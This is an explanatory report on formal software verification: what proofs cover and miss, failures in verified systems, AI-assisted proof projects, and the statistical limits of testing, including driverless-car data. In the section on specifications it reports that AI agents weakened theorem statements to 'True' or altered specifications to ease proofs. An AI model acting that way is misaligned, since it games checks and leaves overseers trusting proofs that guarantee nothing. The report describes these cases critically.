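The system starts in state 1 and can reach all the others. The original rule violates the property in states 7 and 8, and the checker reports the shortest route to a violation:

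1. The reading is normal, maintenance mode is off and the pumps are off (state 1).
2. A technician turns on maintenance mode and the reading goes high (state 7).
3. The pumps are still off.

A tester who tried a thousand high readings with maintenance mode off would have seen the program pass every time.

The builder repairs the rule by letting a high reading override maintenance mode, so the pumps get a command in the next state exactly when the current reading is high. The checker goes through the eight states again and finds that the pumps get a command after all four states with a high reading. The result holds for runs of any length, because even an endless run only moves among these eight states.

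The repaired program can spray hot water at the technician because the property does not cover the technician's safety. Suppose the builder adds a second property, that the program never commands the pumps in the step after maintenance mode is on. In states 7 and 8, one property requires a command and the other forbids it, so no rule can satisfy both. The model lets the builder find this conflict before a technician is injured. The builder then has to change the machine, for example by locking the maintenance switch until the machine is cold and switched off.

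The proof of the repaired rule also leaves out:

- whether the reading matches the true temperature (the program that stopped the pumps when its sensor was left in air could pass this check)
- whether the limit for a "high" reading is low enough to protect the machine
- whether the pumps receive the command and start, the valve is open and there is water in the pipes
- how long a step takes, since the model has no clock and a step could last an hour
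- whether the program on the processor follows the rule in the model.

Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so 300 variables give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers deal with this growth, called state explosion, by simplifying the model or using tools that represent huge sets of states as single formulas. They can also limit the check to runs up to a fixed length, which finds many mistakes but proves nothing about longer runs.

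### Invariants and approximations

Deductive proof uses invariants, statements that are true at the start and remain true after every step, instead of checking states one by one. Suppose the controller now reads a temperature, which can be any whole number, and stores the last reading it used. A suitable invariant is that the program commands the pumps exactly when the stored reading is above the limit. This is true at the start if the stored reading is below the limit and the pumps are off. Each step stores a new reading and sets the command by comparing that reading with the limit, so the invariant is true again afterwards. These two facts prove the invariant for runs of any length and for all of the infinitely many possible temperatures.

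This invariant almost repeats the program, but finding one for a large system can take months. People usually write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes another group of tools, including Dafny and Verus, in which the programmer writes specifications and invariants beside the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. These tools take less work to use, but small edits can break the proof. The developers of Lean cite this as a reason an earlier solver, Z3, was too brittle for verifying whole programs.

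Abstract interpretation is more automatic but less precise. It runs the program on approximations, such as ranges, instead of exact values. Suppose the temperature sensor sends a number from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies it by 100 and stores the result in a variable that can hold at most 65,535. The tool calculates a range of 0 to 102,300 and warns of an overflow. If the sensor could never send more than 600, the range would end at 60,000, and the tool would prove that this overflow cannot happen.

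The ranges include every value that can occur, so a correctly built tool does not miss an overflow. It can, however, give false alarms. If x is between 0 and 10 and y is a copy of x, then x − y is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −10 to 10 and may warn of a negative result. The main drawback is the time engineers spend separating real warnings from false ones. The method works well for general mistakes such as overflow or division by zero, but it rarely shows that a program does what its users want.

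### seL4

The best-known deductive proof of a working system is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they proved that the microkernel's C code follows its specification.

They used refinement, which connects a simple description of a system to a more detailed one. The abstract specification describes the effect of each request that a program can make to the kernel. An executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code is below that. For each pair of levels, the team defined a relation R between upper states σ and lower states s, and proved that

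if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can step from s to s′, then the upper level can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

The code therefore can't do anything that the specification does not allow. It follows that the kernel never crashes and every request to it finishes, as long as the assumptions hold. The model allows programs running on the kernel to do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

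The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines and used more than 150 invariants. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. Students using the kernel and engineers moving it to another type of processor had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found 144 more.

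Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bugs are absent. The team later proved that the specification enforces integrity (no program can change data without permission), confidentiality and availability. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

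seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* publishes the conditions on which all this depends:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct starting state.
- The team has identified every condition needed for the kernel's own access to memory to behave normally. The proof checker cannot confirm that this list is complete.
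- Devices with direct memory access, which read and write memory without going through the processor, are absent or well behaved. A faulty driver for such a device could cause it to overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The team knows this to be false, since a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

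The proofs also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but seL4 advises readers to worry about the other assumptions first.

What seL4's proofs cover depends on the processor. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with a later announcement about 64-bit Arm, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
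|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, in one configuration | Yes, in the same configuration |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

*The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that developed the kernel, describes the machine-code proof for RISC-V as complete, but the configuration list does not.

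Heiser (2026) adds in *seL4* that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and that the version for real-time systems is still unverified. A manufacturer who runs seL4 on all four cores of a chip is therefore using a kernel that the proofs do not cover. Heiser also says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work. By 2026 the seL4 proofs had grown to more than a million lines.

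### CompCert and six CPU-years of random tests

A correct C program can still misbehave if the compiler translates it wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, in Rocq, that if it translates a program without reporting an error, every behaviour of the resulting assembly code is one that the C program allows. The theorem still holds if CompCert rejects a program, and it does not cover what happens after a program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

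*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version of CompCert took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. The proof covers only the steps after CompCert has parsed the program and before it prints the assembly code for other tools to assemble and link. Within those steps, an unproved algorithm decides which values the processor keeps in its fastest storage, and a separate checker that has been proved correct examines the algorithm's output for every program. Because only the checker needs a proof, programmers can improve the algorithm without having to prove it correct.

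*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes tests of CompCert and other compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since different results from a valid program mean that at least one compiler is wrong. Every compiler tested except CompCert had bugs in its middle stages, which transform and optimise the program. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, despite about six CPU-years of testing.

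Testing with random programs found errors in all of CompCert's competitors, so CompCert's result after six CPU-years of the same testing is good evidence that the proof prevented mistakes compiler writers ordinarily make. The testing still covered only a sample of possible programs.

### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that the labor of writing proofs by hand, more than any limit in the theory, has kept verified software out of everyday engineering. The labor required fell sharply in 2025 and 2026.

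*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested language models on proofs about system software written in Rust. Working on their own, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 17 percent of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 50 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 completed 87 percent of the 460 tasks whose original proofs needed extra lemmas. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small model with 7 billion parameters proved 51.67 percent of a set of seL4 theorems. The best earlier result, 27.06 percent, was on a different sample, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than it looks.

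People have also used AI agents to complete whole projects. Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, with help from Claude. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects unsafe uses of memory. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. Wang and colleagues had agents rewrite the core of CompCert and its proofs in Lean.

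| Project | Lines written in the proof assistant | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first version | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |
| Move borrow checker, with AI | 39,000 | 27 working days (estimated at 5 to 6 months without AI) |
| xv6, with AI | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| CompCert in Lean, with AI | 392,000 | About six weeks, with one expert directing |

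The projects are not equally difficult. The CompCert agents had an existing proof to follow, and the xv6 proof is long partly because of how agents write, with about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. But these differences are too small to account for all of the saving in human time. Maintenance also takes less human effort. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 source code, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours.

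Proofs that take less work can also replace assumptions. The xv6 proof covers boot code, assembly code, several processor cores and direct memory access, much of which the seL4 proof assumes to be correct. The xv6 proof depends instead on a detailed model of the hardware. While working on it, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the RISC-V processor model they had adopted. The mistake let one core restore a memory mapping that another core had deleted. They also found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

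### Why specifications still need people

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed AI agents to produce a verified system, from application software to a chip design, in five weeks. It concludes that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them". A proof assistant can check a million lines of proof but not whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted.

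In the CompCert project, the agents' translation compiled without errors, but the first audit found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become "True", which is trivial to prove. Reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and statements used about 59 percent of the recorded tokens (the units of text that language models process).

The xv6 agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. Late in the project, an agent told Kaashoek and Zeldovich that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this in their notes, but the notes were long and the researchers had not read them in full.

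*EconCSLib* (2026), a collection of economics and computing papers translated into Lean, shows the same imbalance. It had 986,391 lines by July 2026, but its developers had not yet done the "expensive" part, having a person confirm that the Lean statements match the papers.

In the CompCert project, reviewers could at least compare each statement with the original. A new system has no original, only what its users expect, and Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification meets an informal expectation. Engineers can prove particular properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did for confidentiality. They can also test whether verified code does what its developers intended, as the seL4 team still does.

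AI can help find errors in specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave agents rough specifications to prove, expecting the proofs to fail, and used the failures to learn where the specifications were wrong. Changing specifications was still the slowest part of their project. Their main theorem is simple enough for a person to judge. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", xv6 can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem would also hold for a system that never printed anything, so someone still has to run xv6 and check that the command produces the expected output.

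## How have formally verified systems failed?

A verified system can crash or lose data even though the theorem proved about it is true. The defect is then usually in one of four places.

| Where the defect lies | Example from the cooling system |
|---|---|
| The specification | The property leaves out the technician who has a pipe open. |
| An assumption about the surroundings | The sensor is in air, so its reading no longer matches the machine's temperature. |
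| The rest of the trusted computing base, such as tools and hardware | A faulty compiler turns the correct program into machine code that ignores high readings. |
| The joining of separately proved parts | One proof shows that the controller commands the pumps at every high reading. Another shows that a power saver cuts the supply to any pump that has been idle for an hour. Both are correct, but a pump without power ignores the command. |

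### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for such defects in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single server, using the protocols MultiPaxos and Raft respectively. Chapar stores values under names and provides a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

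The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the systems with a fuzzer, a program that feeds a system random or awkward inputs. These included duplicated packets, half-finished disk writes and spurious errors from the operating system. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search.

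| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The shim layer is the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The shim layer, the specification and the auxiliary tools typically total only a few hundred lines.

### Specifications that allow too much

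If a client sends a server a request to add one to a counter and gets no reply, it sends the request again. The server has to detect the duplicate or it will add two. IronFleet's server did detect duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that their definition of correctness did not include handling duplicates, and that an application could remove duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the source code to make the limit clear. The comment was worth adding whoever was right about the definition, since even Fonseca's team had not found the omission obvious at first.

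The same method can test other specifications. An engineer breaks the program on purpose and runs the verifier. If the broken program passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code. It needed an average of 18 attempts to expose IronFleet's omission when they targeted one function, and 8,015 when they targeted another.

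Chapar's specification bug was in an example client program. A check meant to detect violations of causal consistency tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail.

Proofs can also leave out whether a system keeps working. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, and neither Verdi nor Chapar aimed to prove that a server would keep responding. Their proofs cover wrong answers, so a server can crash without violating what was proved.

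### Wrong assumptions about the surroundings

Chapar's servers send each other updates using UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, reorder or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues used a duplicate packet to break causal consistency, with three clients connected to three different servers:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request". A's server sends both updates to the other servers.
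2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. Client C's server receives all three updates and applies them.
4. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update. C's server checks that it already has everything this update depends on. It does, so it applies the old update again, and "key" goes back to "NA".
5. Client C reads "Reply" under "key-effect" but finds "NA" under "key". It can see the effect but not the cause.

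The algorithm was designed for a reliable network. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties stated in their model hold. They were right about the theorem, but they had chosen UDP, which does not have those properties. They suggested several repairs, including replacing UDP.

Verdi's shim layer had a similar bug in how it handled disk writes. It saved a snapshot of the server's data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

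Another Verdi bug occurred in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When a server falls behind, the leader of the group lists the entries that the server has missed. The function that builds this list calls itself once per entry, and each call uses some of a limited area of memory called the stack. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The server could then request the same list from the next leader, and eventually bring down the whole group. In the proof assistant, calls use no memory, so the function returns the right list for any number of entries. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs because the environment in which the code ran caused it.

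### Tools and hardware

IronFleet's developers verified their code with Dafny, which passes the logical work to the automatic prover Z3. They had packaged a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed whenever Dafny started it. Dafny counted only errors that Z3 had found, so it printed a summary with zero errors, followed by a message that the prover had died. The build program stopped reading after the summary, treated zero errors as success and compiled the code.

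With this combination of bugs, IronFleet's tools accepted every program, even one that asserted something false. Replacing the libraries would not have been enough, because Z3 can also crash when a computer runs out of memory, and a single file could then pass unchecked without anyone noticing. The developers fixed both bugs, neither of which was in the part of the verifier that checks proofs. They could have caught them with a simple test, by giving the verifier a false statement and confirming that it was rejected.

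A proof about software also depends on the processor that runs it. *Crisis*, a post from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where seL4's developers then worked, discusses Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let an attacker bypass an operating system's security checks. The flaws affected almost all x86 processors made in the previous two decades, and the seL4 proofs gave no protection against these attacks.

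### lean-zip, 2026

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any array of bytes smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack the lean-zip library in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case evidence that the code was proved correct made the agent stop looking for bugs. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found a way to crash its archive parser, which reads ZIP files. They also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean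 program uses.

Both bugs involve the number of bytes that a ZIP file records for each compressed item. The parser in lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed an item of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The programmer classed this as a denial of service, since an attacker could use such files to keep the program from working.

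The memory error appears when the file claims the largest size that fits in 64 bits, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

This is too large for 64 bits, so the total wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads the file into them as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, overwriting the memory that follows. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

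Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which concerns only what the decompressor does with the compressor's output. Nothing had been proved about the archive parser. The runtime error is more serious, because any guarantee a proof gives about a running Lean program depends on the runtime. In Lean's logic, an array is a mathematical object that needs no memory. Comparing the stated size with the size of the file would have prevented both failures in lean-zip, but it would have left other Lean programs exposed to the runtime bug.

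The clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs, and the unproved archive parser had no memory errors of its own either. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right data back.

### KRACK, 2017

The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 has two main parts. The first is the "four-way handshake", in which a client such as a laptop exchanges four messages with an access point such as a home router. Both devices calculate a session key from two random numbers and a shared secret, which is usually based on the Wi-Fi password. The second part is an encryption protocol that uses the session key to protect the data.

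The encryption protocol mixes the session key with a packet number, which goes up by one for each packet, to produce a string of bits called the keystream. It combines the keystream k with the data p by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two packets use the same key and the same packet number, they also use the same keystream, and it cancels out:

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

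An attacker who knows or can guess one packet's contents can then work out the other's.

Researchers had published a security proof for each part. A 2005 analysis showed that the handshake produces a secret key, and a 2002 proof showed that the encryption is secure if the key is secret and no packet number repeats. After 14 years without a successful attack on the handshake, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) how to make the packet numbers repeat. Their attack, known as KRACK, does not require the password:

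1. The attacker copies the access point's network onto another radio channel, gets the client to connect there, and passes messages between the two. The attacker can't read encrypted messages but can block them.
2. The attacker passes on the first three handshake messages. On receiving the third, the client installs the session key, sets the packet number to zero and replies with the fourth message, which the attacker blocks.
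3. The client considers the handshake complete and starts sending encrypted data.
4. The access point is still waiting for the fourth message, so it sends the third one again.
5. The client installs the same key again and resets the packet number to zero. Its next packets reuse numbers that it has already used.

The attacker can then decrypt packets and, with some encryption methods, forge them. Worse, some Linux and Android devices installed an all-zero key.

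The attacker never learns the session key, so the conclusion of the handshake proof still holds. The encryption proof also holds, but it assumes that packet numbers do not repeat, and in the attack they do. Nobody had shown that the handshake never makes a client reuse a packet number, which was necessary to join the two proofs. In a talk on the attack, Vanhoef (2017) pointed out that the proofs had not modelled retransmitted messages. They also left out what happens when a client installs a key a second time. The handshake analysis consisted of proof sketches, but a machine check would not have helped, because the model omitted the behaviour that caused the flaw.

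The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs*, blamed the difficulty of analysing such protocols as a whole and a standard that was vague and hard for researchers to obtain. The standards body then added a countermeasure, but Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it for the group key, which protects messages to all clients at once. They let a client install a new group key, then used a message from a power-saving feature to make it reinstall an older one. The bypass supported Green's point about difficulty, and Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that a formal model of the standard would help.

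Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built such a model in Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols against an attacker who controls the whole network. Their model includes retransmission, key installation and the power-saving feature. Such models normally assume that an attacker without the key learns nothing from encrypted data, so repeated packet numbers are harmless and KRACK can't appear. Cremers and colleagues added rules that let the attacker exploit a repeated number, and they then found the KRACK attacks in the model without countermeasures. They also proved that the session and group keys remain secret when certain countermeasures suggested by Vanhoef and Piessens are in place.

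KRACK was also partly due to a defect in the specification. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (2020) reports that models vulnerable to KRACK violate none of the security properties listed in the Wi-Fi standard, so proving every listed property would not have exposed the attack. The paper proposes an additional property that vulnerable systems violate.

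### Did the proofs do what they were supposed to do?

Defenders of formal verification can point out that these proofs removed the mistakes they covered. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report bugs. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the bug totals.

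Programs that use Raft without a proof of their code offer a closer comparison. Lim (2026), writing for the testing company Antithesis, reports that the company found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested. The protocol has a machine-checked proof, but programmers usually write their own code from the published description, which assumes that a server finishes one operation before it starts another. In HashiCorp Raft, a popular implementation, programmers had moved the handling of some messages to a separate thread (a part of the program that runs at the same time as the rest), apparently for speed. A message could then change the server's record of who was leader while the main thread was still preparing a log entry, which could lead different servers to store different commands at the same position in their logs.

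Antithesis sells the kind of testing that found these bugs, but it also sent HashiCorp a bug report that included the test program. Verdi's developers proved both the Raft protocol and their code for it correct, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bug in it. The contrast suggests that code can still have many bugs when only its design has been proved correct.

The seL4 project reports no mismatch between its verified code and the specification since it completed the proof in 2009, but this record does not count mistakes in the specification itself. The project also had to fix an unverified configuration, which supports virtual machines on several processor cores, because a bug let an ordinary program crash the kernel (seL4, 2024). People had generally assumed that this configuration worked.

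A bug outside the scope of a proof can still destroy a user's data. Verdi had eight bugs around its verified core, and no study here compares how often verified systems and similar unverified ones fail overall. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the proved parts, but doesn't show that the whole system has a low failure rate. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by a company that specialises in formal methods, defends the WPA2 proofs but warns researchers against announcing that they have proved a protocol secure. Readers who think a proof covers more than it does may stop looking for bugs that it doesn't rule out.

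Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A proved component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. In the shim layer, one mistake is enough. Testers can therefore concentrate on the boundary, where there is much less code to cover. The toolkit Fonseca and colleagues built to do this detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share of unknown ones.

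Developers can also prove properties that they would otherwise have to assume. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim bugs. One of Verdi's servers stopped responding when it tried to send a message too large for a UDP packet, but IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages would always fit.

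## How much safety can testing and operating experience show?

Testing and operating experience can expose defects that a proof misses because of its assumptions, but the number of trials limits how much safety they can show. The strictest safety targets would require more trials than anyone could carry out.

### Thirty thousand demands without a failure

Suppose the builder of the cooling system wants to show by testing that the controller fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If each demand fails with probability p, whatever happened on the others, the chance that n demands in a row all succeed is

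P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The builder can claim a failure probability below p with 95 percent confidence if a controller that failed with probability p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the whole test:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For p = 0.0001, the test needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. A test bench that simulates an overheating machine every ten minutes would take seven months to produce that many demands, while one machine in service, with two demands a year, would take 15,000 years.

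If the controller fails once during the test, the builder needs about 47,000 demands in total to make the same claim, assuming the builder does not change the program. Repairing it creates a different program, and the repair may have introduced a new fault, so the cautious course is to start counting again.

The test demands must also resemble the real ones. A tester who repeats the same demand 30,000 times learns little more about a program than by trying it once. The tester also has to notice every failure, which is easy when a pump doesn't start but harder when a program gives a plausible wrong answer.

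Within these limits, testing can support useful estimates of reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. It also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### One failure in a billion hours

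At the FAA's figure for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the same formula requires three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to fly that many hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA. They took a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. If testers run several copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is:

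| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, and one observed failure would still leave a very uncertain estimate.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in service, the testing time falls to about 16 months. The cooling controller also benefits. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip.

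Testers can also fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault tends to take longer to find, and fixing it removes a smaller problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they give figures for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some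 other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also asked how confident an observer should be after seeing no failures at all. For someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of surviving a billion more.

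The observer can reach higher confidence by starting with good reasons to trust the program, but nearly all of that confidence then has to come from those reasons. In one example, someone believes before any testing that the program has a 46 percent chance of running for a million hours without failing. A thousand hours without a failure raise that to 50 percent.

Such a strong initial belief is hard to justify, even if a developer's method has worked on every earlier project. If the method succeeded on all n projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because few developers know whether their earlier products met targets like 10⁻⁹. A proof and experience with similar products can each supply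 part of the belief, but Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining them.

Their argument concerns how much reliability people can show before a system is used, and the system may be far more reliable than that. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this because they had run very many copies. The practical response is to avoid depending on one program to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which analysts may never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. A builder can test for that figure with 30,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safeguards.

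### Driverless cars

Cars are an easier case than aircraft because human drivers crash often enough to provide a measurable standard. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers. The other rows of the table apply their formula to their figures for injuries and crashes.

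| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Real cars will also have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 deaths, to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

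The record has since grown mostly through commercial service. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison over 7.1 million miles found the taxis had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. That distance was too short to show much about severe crashes.

A larger peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, using crash reports filed with the federal road safety agency and mileage supplied by the company. They used police-reported crashes and state mileage data to compare the taxis with people driving the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused any injury,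 set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 types of crash.

Waymo has published more recent figures, not all of which have been peer reviewed. In September 2026, it reported over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo puts the human rate for those severe crashes at 0.21 per million miles, or about 57 over the same distance, so a 95 percent reduction means Waymo had about three. With so few events, chance alone makes the true reduction uncertain, from roughly 85 to 99 percent, though even 85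 percent would be a large improvement.

A clean record in a single city can be weak evidence of safety. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported no severe crashes in 5.4 million miles, a distance over which typical human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 30 percent chance of the same record. The Atlanta evidence is much stronger for injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough for the difference between Waymo and human drivers to be statistically significant.

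Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet that had driven that far would be just short of the 275 million miles in the table. At Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, driving the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate would take 42 years.

The comparison also applies only where the cars have driven. It covers surface streets, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the fleet is restricted to urban roads the company has already mapped. The record therefore supports a claim about taxis on city streets, but is much weaker evidence about motorways or another company's cars.

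### How engineers learn from service

Staged release lets engineers collect evidence from real use while limiting how many people a defect can harm. Under Waymo's plans for new cities, for example, cars first drive with a specialist on board, then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and later carry the public. In Houston, it admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August.

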